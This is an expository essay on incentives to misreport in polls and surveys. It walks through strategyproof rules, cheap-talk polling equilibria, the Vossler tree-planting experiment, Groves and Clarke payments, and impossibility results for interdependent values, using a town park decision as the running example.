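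If everyone is honest, the line gives each of the 997 a value of −$2.50. With the three recorded answers, the total is −$2,501.50, so the council doesn't build the park. If Cara reports $20 instead of $5, the line gives each of the 997 a value of $5, the total is $4,991, and the council builds it. Cara gains $5 by lying. The figure for her own home is now $15 too high. The theorem assumes that this error deters her, but it doesn't, because she cares about getting the park and not about the accuracy of her own figure.

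Cara would have almost as much reason to exaggerate if she also cared about her own figure. Suppose she wants everyone's figure to be accurate and believes that her neighbours also value the park at $5. Each dollar she adds to her answer makes her own figure $1 less accurate but brings 997 other figures 50 cents closer to what she believes is right. She will exaggerate unless she cares at least 498 times as much about her own figure as about each neighbour's.

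The guarantee still holds if the council gives all 1,000 residents, including the respondents, the median answer. The median is then −4, and Cara can't raise it. Because everyone gets the same figure, nobody can accept a worse figure for herself in exchange for better ones for others. An altruist could still report the figure that she thinks suits the pensioners next door.

Chen and colleagues describe a rule that depends even more heavily on the premise. Two people answer, and the council draws the line that gives each of them the other's answer as a prediction. Neither can affect her own prediction, so the rule is strategyproof. But each of them controls the other's prediction completely, so if one cares even slightly about it, she can set it to whatever she likes. (They can also cheat as a pair, since swapping their answers gives both a perfect prediction.)

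A person who supplies several answers and cares about all of them can also gain by misreporting one. Dekel and colleagues give an example in which a rule fits a single number to six answers by least absolute deviations. The first person's true values are 1, 1 and 0, and the second person's are 0, 0 and 1. The numbers 0 and 1 fit equally well, and the tie-break picks 0, which is wrong for two of the first person's three values. If he reports his third value as 1 instead of 0, the result is 1, which is wrong only for that value.

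Dekel and colleagues fit each person's answers separately, replace the answers with that fit, and then fit everyone together. The first person's answers become 1, 1 and 1 whether he lies or not. When the model is a single number, this rule is strategyproof and its total absolute error is at most three times the minimum, the best guarantee possible for a strategyproof rule without payments. But the rule is not strategyproof even for ordinary straight lines. For models with two or more coefficients, they conjecture that any strategyproof rule able to produce every possible model must be a dictatorship.

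When such a rule works, sampling weakens it only a little. If people care about many points and the council asks them about a random selection, the rule becomes *approximately strategyproof*, which means nobody can gain more than a small stated amount by lying. To halve that amount, the council needs to ask each person about four times as many questions.

### The model selection curse

Many models rely on characteristics that people report about themselves. Eliaz and Spiegler (2018), in *The Model Selection Curse*, ask whether people should report such characteristics honestly to a system whose only aim is to predict what is best for them. Lying can benefit them even though the system's aim matches their own interests.

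Suppose an app recommends a daily dose of a medicine. The right dose is 10 mg for non-smokers and 11 mg for smokers, but the app doesn't know this. It has one measurement from a non-smoker and one from a smoker. Each measurement has an 80 percent chance of being 1 mg too low and a 20 percent chance of being 4 mg too high, so the errors average zero. To avoid mistaking noise for a real difference, the app takes smoking into account only if the two measurements differ by at least 5 mg. Otherwise it recommends their average to everyone.

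| Errors (non-smoker, smoker) | Probability | Measurements | Dose if the user reports not smoking | Dose if the user reports smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | 64% | 9, 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| +4, +4 | 4% | 14, 15 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| +4, −1 | 16% | 14, 10 | 12 | 12 |
| −1, +4 | 16% | 9, 15 | 9 | 15 |

A smoker's report makes no difference in the first three rows, so she only needs to think about the last. There, one measurement was far too high and the other slightly too low, so the app uses smoking and greatly exaggerates its effect. If she admits that she smokes, she gets 15 mg, which is 4 mg too much. If she denies it, she gets 9 mg, which is only 2 mg too little. She is better off lying if the harm grows with the square of the error.

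Eliaz and Spiegler named the effect after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be someone who overestimated what the item was worth. Their model needs both noise and selection to produce it. If the measurements were exact, or if the app always used smoking, honesty would be best. (The second of these results also requires equally many measurements from smokers and non-smokers.)

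Honesty is also best if the errors are symmetric, so that an error of +2 is as likely as an error of −2. Every pair of errors then has an equally likely counterpart that leaves the difference between the measurements unchanged and shifts their midpoint equally far in the opposite direction. So whatever difference the app finds, the midpoint is right on average. The two doses are equally far above and below the midpoint, so a smoker does better with the smokers' dose unless the app has the direction of the effect wrong, which on average it doesn't. In the example, the errors are asymmetric, and whenever the app uses smoking, the midpoint is 12 mg instead of the correct 10.5 mg.

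No amount of data removes the incentive to misreport if the true effect of smoking is below about 1.6 mg and the errors and the 5 mg threshold stay the same. But with an effect that small, a large sample will almost never show a difference of 5 mg, so the smoker's expected gain from misreporting shrinks towards zero. In practice, statisticians also lower the threshold as the sample grows. Eliaz and Spiegler leave open whether the threshold falls fast enough to make honesty optimal.

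### When an answer changes the next question

In some surveys, each question is based on earlier answers, which saves time but gives respondents another reason to lie. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) studies this problem in economics experiments where people choose between options and receive something they chose.

Suppose an experimenter wants to know what sure amount a woman values as much as a coin toss for $0 or $8. The true answer is $3. The experimenter offers her a choice between the coin toss and a sure $4, then twice more offers a sure amount, higher if she has just chosen the toss and lower if she has just taken the money. One of her three choices is then carried out at random. If she is honest, she takes the $4, turns down $2 and takes $3, so her choices are worth $4, $3 and $3 to her. If she pretends that the coin toss is worth $5 to her, she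 turns down the $4 and so gets higher offers of $6 and then $5, both of which she takes. Her choices are then worth $3, $6 and $5.

One solution is to let people exaggerate and then correct for the exaggeration. Echenique and Prasad study a version where the sure amount rises step by step until the person accepts. They show that, with suitable payment probabilities and some assumptions about preferences, people overstate their value by a predictable amount, so the experimenter can work out the true value to within a small error.

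Their main result instead keeps the gain from lying small. The experimenter wants to learn how likely a person thinks each of *n* events is (rain, snow or sunshine, say). To find out, the experimenter repeatedly asks the person to choose between two packages of rewards that pay different amounts depending on which event happens. Each package is the best available for someone with one particular set of beliefs. Every answer rules out some beliefs, and the next question compares two packages for beliefs that are still possible. The person receives the package they choose in the last question. After enough honest answers, only beliefs very close to the person's own remain, so the last package is almost the best for that person, and lying could have gained them very little.

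With high probability, the procedure learns an honest person's beliefs to within an error of *ε* and limits the gain from lying to *τ*, if the number of questions is of the order of

*n*^(3/2) × log *n* × max(log(*n*/*ε*), log(1/*τ*)).

A simpler method that searches for each probability in turn needs only about *n* × log(*n*/*ε*) questions, but people can easily manipulate it. A person can pretend to think that the last event is very likely so that the experimenter offers a large sure amount in the final question. With the safer procedure, asking a constant factor more questions also makes it likely that the experimenter learns a strategic person's beliefs accurately.

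The guarantee depends on giving each person the package they chose last. In a survey about the park, all 1,000 residents share one outcome, so the council cannot give a respondent a personal reward of this kind.

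## Answering a poll that a decision-maker will act on

The rules in the previous section fix in advance what the council will do with each answer. Most polls have no such rules, and governments, candidates and voters do whatever seems best to them after seeing the results. Economists call these answers *cheap talk*, meaning messages that carry no direct penalty and that nobody can verify. Crawford and Sobel set out the standard model in 1982, with one informed sender and one decision-maker.

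Respondents must guess how the decision-maker will interpret their answers, and the decision-maker must guess who is being honest. Researchers look for an *equilibrium*, in which no respondent can gain by answering differently and the decision-maker draws the right conclusions from the answers. Truth-telling is an equilibrium if honesty is best for each respondent when the others are honest and the decision-maker believes the answers. This is a weaker standard than strategyproofness, which requires honesty to be best even when the others are dishonest.

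### Why large polls invite lies

*Information Aggregation in Polls* (Morgan and Stocken, 2008) extended the standard model to many senders. The best policy depends on a fact that nobody knows for certain. Each constituent has one private piece of evidence about it, which points either up or down. Constituents also differ in ideology, so some would want a higher policy than others even if they all knew the fact. The policymaker has the median ideology and no evidence of her own. She asks a known number of constituents which way their evidence points, then chooses the policy she thinks best.

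Suppose the town has approved the park and must decide how much to spend on it. The council wants to spend $1,000 for each percent of residents who would use the park, and it starts out thinking every percentage equally likely. It asks *n* residents whether they would use it. If *l* of them say yes and the council believes them, its best estimate of the share of users is

(*l* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

*Strategic information transmission networks* (Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani, 2013) uses this formula in a closely related model. One more yes raises the council's spending by $100,000/(*n* + 2).

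Dora wouldn't use the park, but she wants the council to spend $5,000 more on it than the council would choose to on the same evidence. If the council asks four people, a false yes from her raises spending by $16,667. On average, honesty leaves spending $5,000 below what she wants and lying puts it $11,667 above, so she tells the truth. If the council asks 18 people, a false yes raises spending by $5,000, which on average gives her the amount she wants, so she lies. When a respondent's loss grows with the square of the gap between actual spending and what she wants, she is honest as long as her disagreement with the council is no more than half the effect of her answer.

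| Respondents | Effect of one answer on spending | Largest disagreement at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $16,667 | $8,333 |
| 8 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 18 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| 98 | $1,000 | $500 |

Morgan and Stocken's general result has the same form. Everyone tells the truth in equilibrium only if the poll is fairly small and people's ideologies are fairly similar, and beyond some finite size full honesty is impossible. Having a lot of influence made lying more tempting in the earlier examples, but here it makes lying risky because Dora can say only yes or no and can't choose how much to exaggerate.

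A second reader can also keep Dora honest. Suppose a charity sees the same poll. It is keener on parks than she is and will spend $5,000 more than she wants on a park of its own. A false yes would move the council closer to her ideal and the charity further from it. If she cares equally about both parks, then under Galeotti and colleagues' condition, her incentive to lie depends on how far her position is from the average of the two readers' positions. The two are the same here, so she has no reason to lie, however many people answer.

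### Centrists and extremists

A large poll can be informative even though most people don't answer honestly. In Morgan and Stocken's large-poll equilibrium, centrists, whose views are close to the policymaker's, tell the truth, while extremists give the answer that suits their ideology, whatever their evidence. As the poll grows, centrists make up a shrinking share of respondents, but their number rises. If enough people have views on both sides of the policymaker's, the centrists' answers eventually reveal the fact she wants to know. According to *A Brief Survey on Rational Choice Models of Polling* (Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani, 2008), no poll can fully reveal that fact if her views are isolated.

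Suppose a city asks the same question about a park, the amounts by which residents disagree with its council are spread evenly between −$50,000 and +$50,000, and the council knows each respondent's amount. With 120 respondents, about 10 are close enough to the council to tell the truth. With 10,200 respondents, about 100 are, so the council needs 85 times as many respondents to get ten times as many honest answers.

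Now suppose that 60 percent of the city would use the park. Of the 10,200 respondents, 60 centrists say yes, and so do all 5,050 people who want more spending than the council does. The published result is 50.1 percent, with a margin of error of about one point. A council that understands how people are answering looks only at the 100 centrists and gets 60 percent, with a margin of about ten points. The usual calculation therefore gives the wrong estimate and overstates its precision. Morgan and Stocken construct estimators that correct for strategic answers, but these require the analyst to know how people with different ideologies respond.

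### When candidates or voters read the poll

Meirowitz (2005), in *Polling games and information revelation in the Downsian framework*, replaces the policymaker with two candidates who only want to win. Both see the poll and adopt the position they expect the median voter to like best, so respondents in effect face a single decision-maker. In most versions of the model, people don't report their favourite policies honestly. This result requires that respondents care about the platforms and can shift them by answering.

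This result holds even if the candidates see only the median answer. The median rule discussed earlier was strategyproof because the council had committed itself to adopting the median, which these candidates have not done. Suppose they expected the median voter to be at 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, and a poll with a median of 60 moves their estimate only to 55. The respondent at 60 then has a reason to give a higher number. A simpler question, asking only which candidate people prefer, can reveal some information in equilibrium. But Bernhardt and colleagues point out that the people who name a candidate may not be the people who will vote for that candidate, because some of them answer to move the platforms toward their own positions.

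Polls can also affect who turns out to vote. In *What's in a Poll?* (2008), Burke and Taylor assume that the same citizens answer the poll and then decide whether to vote, and that voting is equally burdensome for everyone. Honest answers are an equilibrium if the electorate is small and the burden of voting is close to zero. With three voters, a truthful poll can show two of them that they are the majority, which makes them more likely to win if the burden is low enough. In larger electorates, or when voting is more burdensome, respondents do better by misleading other voters. An honestly answered poll can make society better off by discouraging the minority from voting when they would lose anyway.

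Luxen (2020), in *Polls and Elections*, studies a large electorate that doesn't know which of two candidates, A and B, has more support. A vote makes a difference only if it creates or breaks a tie, which a vote for the trailing candidate is more likely to do. That candidate's supporters therefore turn out at a higher rate, which researchers call the underdog effect. A supporter of A can help A by telling the pollster that she prefers B, since this encourages A's supporters to vote and makes B's complacent. If voters learned anything from the poll, respondents would have a reason to give the opposite answer. In equilibrium, the poll is therefore uninformative, and voters behave as if there had been no poll.

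In an extension of the model, some respondents always tell the truth, and the poll is informative if they make up more than half of the sample. For example, if 60 percent are honest and everyone else says the opposite of what they think, a true lead of 55 to 45 appears as 51 to 49.

The harm from an accurate poll depends on how the cost of voting varies between people in the model. In Luxen's model it varies smoothly, so the underdog effect narrows the majority's lead without removing it, and the majority almost surely wins a large election. In Goeree and Großer's earlier model everyone has the same cost, so the underdog effect cancels the lead, and after an accurate poll each side is equally likely to win.

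Laboratory evidence on the underdog effect is mixed. In an experiment by Agranov and colleagues, reported in *What Makes Voters Turn Out*, participants could vote for Red, vote for Blue or abstain. Some saw no poll, some were told which colour was likely to have the majority, and some first took part in a poll of voting intentions and saw its result. Luxen reports that this experiment found no underdog effect, though several others had. Agranov and colleagues suggest that people may like voting for the winner. If so, a supporter of A helps A most by telling the pollster the truth.

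### Which question formats invite truth

Surveys that put a value on public goods usually go to an agency that hasn't said how it will use the results. In *Truth in Consequentiality*, Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012) prove that respondents still have no reason to lie if four conditions from earlier work by Carson and Groves hold. The conditions are that respondents care about the outcome, the authority can make people pay, the question is a yes-or-no vote on a single project, and more yes votes sometimes make that project more likely but never less likely.

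The proof takes one line. If a resident changes her vote on the park, her expected benefit changes by

(change in the probability of the park) × (her benefit with the park − her benefit without it).

Switching a vote from yes to no can't make the park more likely, so someone who wants the park can't gain by voting no. For the same reason, someone who doesn't want it can't gain by voting yes. Respondents only need to believe that the conditions hold and that their votes might affect the decision. They don't have to know the agency's rule or guess how others will vote.

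Dora's question also had a yes-or-no answer, but her answer wasn't a vote on a single project, because spending could take any value. Such a vote can fail in the same way if people suspect the agency has other plans. A resident who would accept a park at $30 may vote no if she thinks rejecting it will lead to an offer at $20.

Other formats break the conditions more openly:

- **Voluntary donations.** If the agency asks how much people would donate to a park, a generous answer makes the park more likely and commits nobody to paying. Carson and Groves expect the survey to overstate the park's value and actual donations to understate it, because people can leave the paying to others. Questions about buying a new product also invite people to overstate their interest, since they can decide later whether to buy it.
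- **Three or more options.** As in the earlier vote among *a*, *b* and *c*, people may abandon a favourite with little support to keep out the option they like least.
- **A series of yes-or-no questions.** Vossler and colleagues add the conditions that the agency carries out at most one project, that each project matches a policy it might really adopt, and that each vote affects only the project it is about. A resident who thinks that the council will choose among the approved versions of the park might reject an acceptable $60 version to help a $30 one.

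Asking people to name an amount encourages them to exaggerate, even when the decision-maker wants to do the best for everyone. *Communication for Public Goods* (Kawamura, 2008) models a decision-maker who tries to choose the average of people's ideal policies, with each person's ideal equally likely to be anywhere on a scale. Suppose a council asks ten residents to name an amount between $0 and $100,000. A resident who wants $70,000 expects a result of $52,000 if she is honest and believed, since she expects the others to average $50,000. If she says $100,000 and is believed, she expects $55,000. Everyone whose ideal isn't exactly $50,000 has a reason to exaggerate, and it grows stronger as more people answer.

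If the council asks only whether each person wants more or less than $50,000, residents cannot exaggerate. The council treats "more" as $75,000 and "less" as $25,000. The resident who wants $70,000 expects $52,500 if she says "more" and $47,500 if she says "less", so she tells the truth. Kawamura shows that an informative equilibrium with two answers exists no matter how many people take part. The council learns less from each person but can trust the answers. An agency that needs more detail could pay for truthful answers or try choice-matching, which rewards people according to how their answers compare with those of others.

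Some researchers instead warn respondents that people tend to overstate their values in surveys. They call this a "cheap talk" script, though it has little to do with the game-theory term. Carson and Groves argue that the warning shouldn't affect a well-designed yes-or-no vote unless it changes what people believe about the project or the bill. With three options, the warning can lead people to answer strategically by changing what they expect others to choose.

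### An experiment with real trees

In 2009, Vossler and colleagues asked 220 people in Quebec City to vote yes or no on 12 tree-planting projects on farmland. The projects differed in length, number of rows and location (beside a stream or a road), and would cost each participant between C$10 and C$75. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups:

| Group | What the votes decided | People | Said that others' likely votes affected at least one of their own |
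|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lottery | A die picked one project, and its share of yes votes was its chance of going ahead | 58 | 7 |
| Combined lottery | Every vote put a chip in a bag, and one draw decided the outcome | 55 | 7 |
| Undisclosed rule | A real project and real payments, by a rule that participants learned only afterwards | 52 | 13 |
| Survey only | No direct payment or planting, but the results would go to a government agency | 55 | 1 |

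The two lotteries gave each project the same chance of going ahead for any set of votes, but the first made it easier to see that each vote affected only one project. Participants in the first three groups actually paid if a project went ahead, and their votes led to three plantings.

The values estimated for the three paying groups were statistically indistinguishable. Not knowing the rule made little difference to the average, although individual values varied more than in the separate lottery. The survey-only group gave higher values. Its estimated average for a 600-metre roadside windbreak with three rows of trees was C$59.63, compared with C$45.05 in the separate lottery.

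The researchers also asked participants how much they thought the authorities would take their choices into account. In the survey-only group, 25 of the 55 thought their influence would be weak at best. Without these 25, the group's values no longer differed statistically from those of the paying groups. This supports the idea that people answer more truthfully when they think a survey matters. But only 30 people remained in the survey-only group, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also didn't assign these beliefs at random, and people who trust the authorities may differ in other ways from those who don't.

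Liu and Swallow (2021), in *Incentive Compatibility and the Consequences When It Is Missing*, estimated how often people making choices about payments for water quality chose the option that was really best for them. The share was lowest in a purely hypothetical referendum and rose when the choice had consequences for policy or payment.

People who believe a survey matters may still state less than their full value. Someone may expect the council to act on her answer and then botch the park. Sun, in *Shaded Truth under Consequential Risk*, shows that a respondent who is indifferent to risk should then multiply the park's value to her by the chance that the council delivers it. If she values a finished park at $50 and thinks the council has a 60 percent chance of delivering it, she should answer $30. Analysts often discard such low answers as protests, but Sun argues that they contain information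 about both the park and the council.

### Do respondents really think like this?

Few people work out an equilibrium before answering a questionnaire. In Quebec, 28 of the 220 participants (13 percent) said that thinking about other people's votes had changed at least one of their own. This is only a rough count of strategic answers. It may include people who were being altruistic, and it may miss people who say yes to everything because it is free, since they don't need to think about others' votes. Only one person in the survey-only group reported voting strategically, yet that group's values were about a third higher than those in the separate lottery.

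Carson and Groves reply that incentives explain which surveys are inaccurate. Polls on two-candidate races and referendums are usually accurate close to the vote, while surveys greatly overstate voluntary donations and tend to overpredict sales of new products. Neither constant honesty nor constant exaggeration would explain this difference, because either would make referendum and donation surveys about equally accurate. People could produce this pattern through simple reasoning, such as noticing that saying yes costs nothing and might help, so it is much weaker evidence that they follow the more elaborate strategies in the models of Morgan and Stocken or Luxen.

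Vossler and colleagues suspect that their participants were mostly honest because the task was complicated and the policy process opaque, which made useful lies hard to find. *Network Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why uncertainty might encourage honesty. People who can't put probabilities on the effects of their answers, and who judge each answer by its worst possible result, may prefer the truth because they could regret overstating when they should have understated, or the reverse.

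Vossler and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for hotly debated topics, where people have entrenched views and more reason to look for a lie that helps them. Even a few strategic respondents can change the result of a small survey. If 13 percent of the town's residents would answer strategically, a random sample of ten has about a 75 percent chance of including at least one of them. If that person writes $2,000 instead of $20, the average rises by $198.

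## Charging respondents for their effect on people who were not asked

A resident who writes $2,000 instead of $20 pays nothing for exaggerating, but she might stop if she had to pay for her answer's effect on everyone else. *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (Clarke, 1971) works out such payments for decisions about goods that people must share, such as a park. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) does so for a conglomerate whose head needs accurate reports from division managers. Both schemes make each person treat other people's gains and losses as her own.

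### Groves and Clarke payments

For now, we set aside the 990 unsampled people and assume the council builds the park if the ten answers add up to zero or more. Under Groves's scheme, if the council builds, each respondent receives the sum of the other nine answers, or pays that amount if the sum is negative. If the council doesn't build, nobody pays or receives anything.

Ella values the park at $20, and the other nine answers add up to −$12. If the council builds, she gets a park worth $20 and pays $12, so she ends up $8 ahead. Whenever the council builds, her gain is

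(her true value) + (sum of the other nine answers),

and otherwise it is zero. She therefore wants the council to build if this sum is positive and not if it is negative. If she reports her true value, the council does exactly that. A higher answer can only get her a park that leaves her worse off once she has paid, and a lower answer can only lose her one that would have left her better off. This is true whether or not the other nine people are honest, so the scheme is strategyproof. Economists call truth a *dominant strategy* here.

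The scheme is expensive. If the other nine answers add up to $50, the council pays Ella $50 even though it would have built without her. If all ten answers add up to $100, the council pays $900 in total, because each answer counts towards nine other people's payments.

Clarke's version avoids this. The council can subtract any amount that depends only on the other nine answers without changing Ella's incentives, because she can't affect that amount. It subtracts the sum of those nine answers whenever the sum is positive. People then pay only if they change the decision. If the others' answers add up to −$12 and Ella's $20 gets the park built, she pays $12. If they add up to $15 and a man who writes −$40 stops the park, he pays $15. *Incentive-based Decentralization* states the principle that anyone who changes a yes-or-no decision pays the net value that everyone else placed on the opposite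 course.

In *Imperfect Personal Information and the Demand Revealing Process*, Green and Laffont mention their proof that if answering truthfully is a dominant strategy and the council always builds when the values add up to more than zero, the payments must be Groves's, plus or minus an amount that depends only on other people's answers.

### Letting a random sample decide

In their other 1977 paper, Green and Laffont apply Groves's scheme to a random sample whose answers decide for the whole population. A larger sample makes mistakes less likely, and mistakes do more harm in a larger population because they also affect everyone outside the sample. But the payments grow with the square of the sample size. If *n* answers average *w* dollars and the council builds, the payments add up to *n*(*n* − 1)*w*. Green and Laffont deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that all this money is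 lost, although payments from taxpayers to respondents are mostly transfers.

They prove that in large populations the best sample size grows no faster than the cube root of the population. The table converts their simulation to dollars, assuming that residents' values have a standard deviation of $100 and that the council's prior guess at the average is $0, with a standard deviation of $10.

| Population | Best sample | Gain per resident over using the prior guess alone |
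|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | $0.62 |
| 10,000 | 22 | $1.28 |
| 100,000 | 85 | $2.29 |
| 1 million | 238 | $3.08 |
| 10 million | 573 | $3.54 |
| 100 million | 1,300 | $3.77 |

If the council knew everyone's value for free, the gain would be about $4 per resident, so a large country could get most of the benefit by asking a tiny share of its people, while a town of 1,000 would gain little. Whether it is worth asking anyone also depends on how unsure the council is. If its prior guess is +$10 instead of $0, no sample is worth the payments in a population of a million or less, because the answers would seldom change the decision.

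The samples are so small mainly because Green and Laffont use Groves's generous payments and count them as waste. Under the same assumptions, a sample of 1,000 would receive about $4.2 million on average under Groves's scheme but pay only about $190 in total under Clarke's. In *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, Hellwig (2021) proves that when people's values all depend on some shared unknown, as in Green and Laffont's model, the total surplus from such charges tends to zero as the number of participants grows. In a large group it is rare for anyone to change the decision, so usually nobody pays.

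### Whether respondents find out what they want

If Ella's answer almost never changes the decision, she also has little reason to think about it. In their paper on imperfect information, Green and Laffont assume that people don't know their own values but can find them out at some cost in time or effort. Before doing so, each person's best guess is $0, with a standard deviation of *r*. Someone who doesn't investigate does best to answer 0. If *m* other respondents have found out their values, then under Clarke's scheme it is worth

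(*r*/√(2π)) × (√(*m* + 1) − √*m*)

to Ella to find out hers. With *r* = $100, that is $6.47 if nine others know their values, $2.00 if 99 do and 63 cents if 999 do. If an evening with the plans costs her the equivalent of $1, she will spend it when she is one of 100 informed respondents but not when she is one of 1,000.

In equilibrium, only people whose cost is below some cut-off investigate. The cut-off falls towards zero as the sample grows, but the number of informed answers still rises. If costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, making a large sample eight times larger halves the share of people who investigate and quadruples their number. The best sample size is then a fixed share of the population. It grows much faster than the cube root of the population because the loss in this model includes the cost of investigating but not the payments.

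That result is optimistic, because everyone who hasn't investigated answers 0, which makes them easy to spot. Green and Laffont note that if these people wrote plausible figures instead, the extra noise could limit the useful sample size. The people who find it easy to work out their values may also not be typical. Parents of small children probably already know what a playground is worth to them, and their answers would stand in for everyone's. The council could pay all respondents for their time, but it couldn't check whether they had spent it working out their values.

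### When an answer changes its own payment

So far the council has acted only on the ten answers, but it wants to act on the total for all 1,000 residents, including the values it imputes to the 990 who were not asked. With the earlier pooling formula, a prior guess of zero and *k* = 1, those imputed values add up to 90 times the sum of the ten answers.

If Groves's scheme were extended to pay Ella the estimated welfare of everyone else, including the unsampled people, her own answer would affect her payment. Each dollar of overstatement would add $90 to her payment whenever the council builds, so she would gain by writing the largest figure the council will accept.

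Clarke's charge fails too, though less obviously. Suppose the other nine answers add up to −$30. If Ella truthfully writes $20, the estimated total for the town is −$910 and the council doesn't build the park. If she writes $40, the estimate is +$910 and the council builds it. Other people account for $870 of that estimate, so they appear to gain from the park and Ella is charged nothing. She gets a park worth $20 to her for free because her lie also raised the estimate of what her neighbours want.

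The council can fix this by calculating Ella's charge from the other answers alone. Her *critical value* is the lowest report that would tip the decision to yes, given everyone else's answers, which here is $30. If the council builds the park, it charges her $30, whether she wrote $31 or $31,000. If the park is worth more than $30 to her, she wants it at that price and gets it by telling the truth. If it is worth less, telling the truth keeps her from paying more than it is worth to her. Sealed-bid auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid work the same way, since that bid is the lowest amount that would have won.

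Some respondents have a negative critical value, which means the council will build unless they object strongly enough. If a man's critical value is −$15, the council charges him nothing when it builds and $15 when his answer stops it.

The council can also use a prior guess other than zero. Green and Laffont note in a footnote that this guess then works like an answer from the government. If the council uses the earlier guess that the average resident would lose $5, Ella's critical value rises from $30 to $34.95.

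### Respondents with large weights

The same method works for weighted surveys. Suppose the council counts one respondent's answer 30 times, and the weighted answers of everyone else add up to −$60. The council builds if 30 times her answer is at least $60, so her critical value is $2, which is what she pays.

Charging her the full $60, which may seem fairer, would give her a reason to understate what the park is worth to her. If it is worth $20, she would write $1 to avoid the bill, and the council would wrongly conclude that the people she represents hardly want a park. Nath and Sandholm (2019), in *Efficiency and budget balance in general quasi-linear domains*, describe a general class of such rules, called *affine maximisers*, which choose the option with the largest weighted sum of values. To keep people honest under these rules, the council has to divide the others' weighted loss by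 the respondent's own weight.

This makes a large weight valuable, because a respondent who counts only once would have to pay $60 for the same change in the decision. If the weights depend on what people say about their age or housing, the discount gives them a reason to lie about those things instead. The method is safe only if the council takes the weights from records that respondents can't falsify.

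The charge also assumes respondents care only about the current decision and their own money. The shopkeeper who wants to influence next year's decision about the high street might pay $30 to change what the council believes about his neighbours.

### Why the repair stops at simple choices

A critical value exists only if raising an answer never turns a yes into a no. Inference models that give some people negative weights, as in the surname survey, break this condition. Suppose Ella has such a weight, and the council builds the park if she writes $10 but not if she writes $20. If she values the park at $20, she has no reason to lie only if the council charges her at least $20 more when it builds than when it doesn't. If she values it at $10, that difference can be at most $10, so no set of charges makes honesty her best choice in both cases.

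Charges can still work with more than two outcomes if each respondent reports a single number. Suppose the council asks how many times a month people would visit. Each monthly visit is worth $2 to Ella in a small park and $3 in a large one. Given the other answers, the council builds a small park if she says at least 3 and a large one if she says at least 8. The council should charge her $6 for the small park and $14 for the large one. She is then indifferent between no park and the small one at 3 visits, and between the small and large parks at 8. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, show that step-by-step charges like these work in general under one condition. If a higher number raises one option's value to the respondent relative to another's, it must also raise that option's estimated total value relative to the other's.

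The difficulty begins when people give a separate answer for each option. Suppose the council must build a park or a pool. It knows little about what people think of parks, so an extra dollar in Ella's answer about the park adds $90 to the values it imputes to others. It has good evidence about pools from other towns, so an extra dollar in her answer about the pool adds only $9.

Suppose the park and the pool are each worth $1 more to Ella than before. She would still pay the same amount to switch from one to the other. So if her values give her no clue about other people's answers, no payment scheme gives her a new reason to change what she writes. But the council needs to know about the change, because it should raise its estimate of the park's total value by $91 and the pool's by $10, including Ella's own dollar in each case. That can be enough to change the best choice.

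Economists say people have *interdependent values* when one person's information changes what an outcome is worth to others. The usual example is an auction for an oil field, where each bidder knows something about how much oil there is. Ella's answer changes the council's estimate of what the park is worth to her neighbours, not what it is actually worth to them. For the council's decision, each unsampled person is like a bidder with no information of his own, whose value depends entirely on what others know.

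### The impossibility result

Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that in such cases there is usually no way to get both honest answers and the best decision. They assume that people's information is statistically independent, that at least one person's information consists of more than one number, and that money adds to or subtracts from a person's benefit one for one. For a person who has one piece of information about each of two options A and B, both of which have a chance of being chosen, honesty and the best decision are compatible only if

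(effect on her own value of A) ÷ (effect on her own value of B) = (effect on everyone's total value of A) ÷ (effect on everyone's total value of B).

Each effect is the change in value when the relevant piece of information rises by one unit. For Ella the left side is 1/1 and the right side is 91/10. The two sides match if nobody's information affects anyone else's value, or if the council extrapolates equally from answers about the park and the pool. Otherwise they match only by coincidence.

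The result is strong because it holds even if honesty only has to be best on average, when everyone else is honest, and the council may lose or make any amount of money. Even a very slight dependence between people's values can rule out a perfect decision.

In another version of the theorem, someone has information that matters to others but not to herself. For example, a resident who wants the park may know whether the pensioners next door would use it, but she has the same reason to say yes whether or not they would.

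Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, found that the impossibility depends on people being unable to observe what the decision turns out to be worth to them. If they can observe it, an efficient scheme exists. A council might build the park first, ask people a year later what it has been worth to them, and settle the payments then. But by then it couldn't undo a mistaken decision, and it would have to ask the 990 what the park was worth to them.

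### Small payments for people with small influence

Jehiel and Moldovanu call independence their most restrictive assumption, and surveys don't satisfy it. The council extrapolates from Ella to her neighbours because it thinks their values are correlated. Her own values are therefore some evidence of how the other respondents are likely to answer.

McLean and Postlewaite (2015), in *Implementation with interdependent valuations*, use this correlation. They start with a list of possible facts that affect what the options are worth, and work out how likely each fact is if everyone reports honestly. A person's *informational size* measures how much she could change those probabilities by lying. It is the smallest *ε* such that, whatever she knows and whatever she falsely claims, the probability that her lie shifts those probabilities by more than *ε* in total is at most *ε*. The idea goes back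 to their 2002 paper, *Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility*.

Suppose the council uses the version of Clarke's charge that failed above, in which Ella's own answer affects the estimate of other people's welfare. McLean and Postlewaite show that she can then gain at most

2*M*(*n* − 1) × (total shift in the probabilities),

where *n* is the number of people and *M* is the most that any outcome can be worth to one of them. So if a lie can hardly change what the council believes about the facts, it can hardly benefit the liar.

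The council also pays each respondent a reward that depends on how well her answer predicts other people's answers. If her true information gives her different expectations about those answers than any false claim would imply, she expects the highest reward from telling the truth. A small reward is enough to outweigh what she could gain by lying, as long as her informational size is small compared with the difference in expectations.

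This is consistent with Jehiel and Moldovanu's theorem because it drops the theorem's assumption of independence. McLean and Postlewaite got a similar result earlier, in *Informational Size and Efficient Auctions* (2004), for auctions in which each bidder's information consists of several numbers. Their *Informational size and two-stage mechanisms* (2015) describes a version with two stages. The first stage asks people what they know about the shared facts. Once everyone has the same facts, only private values remain, which ordinary Clarke charges can handle.

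### Why cheap honesty isn't free

In large polls, people like Dora, who wanted the council to spend $5,000 more on the park, lie even though each answer has little effect. This may seem to conflict with the results above.

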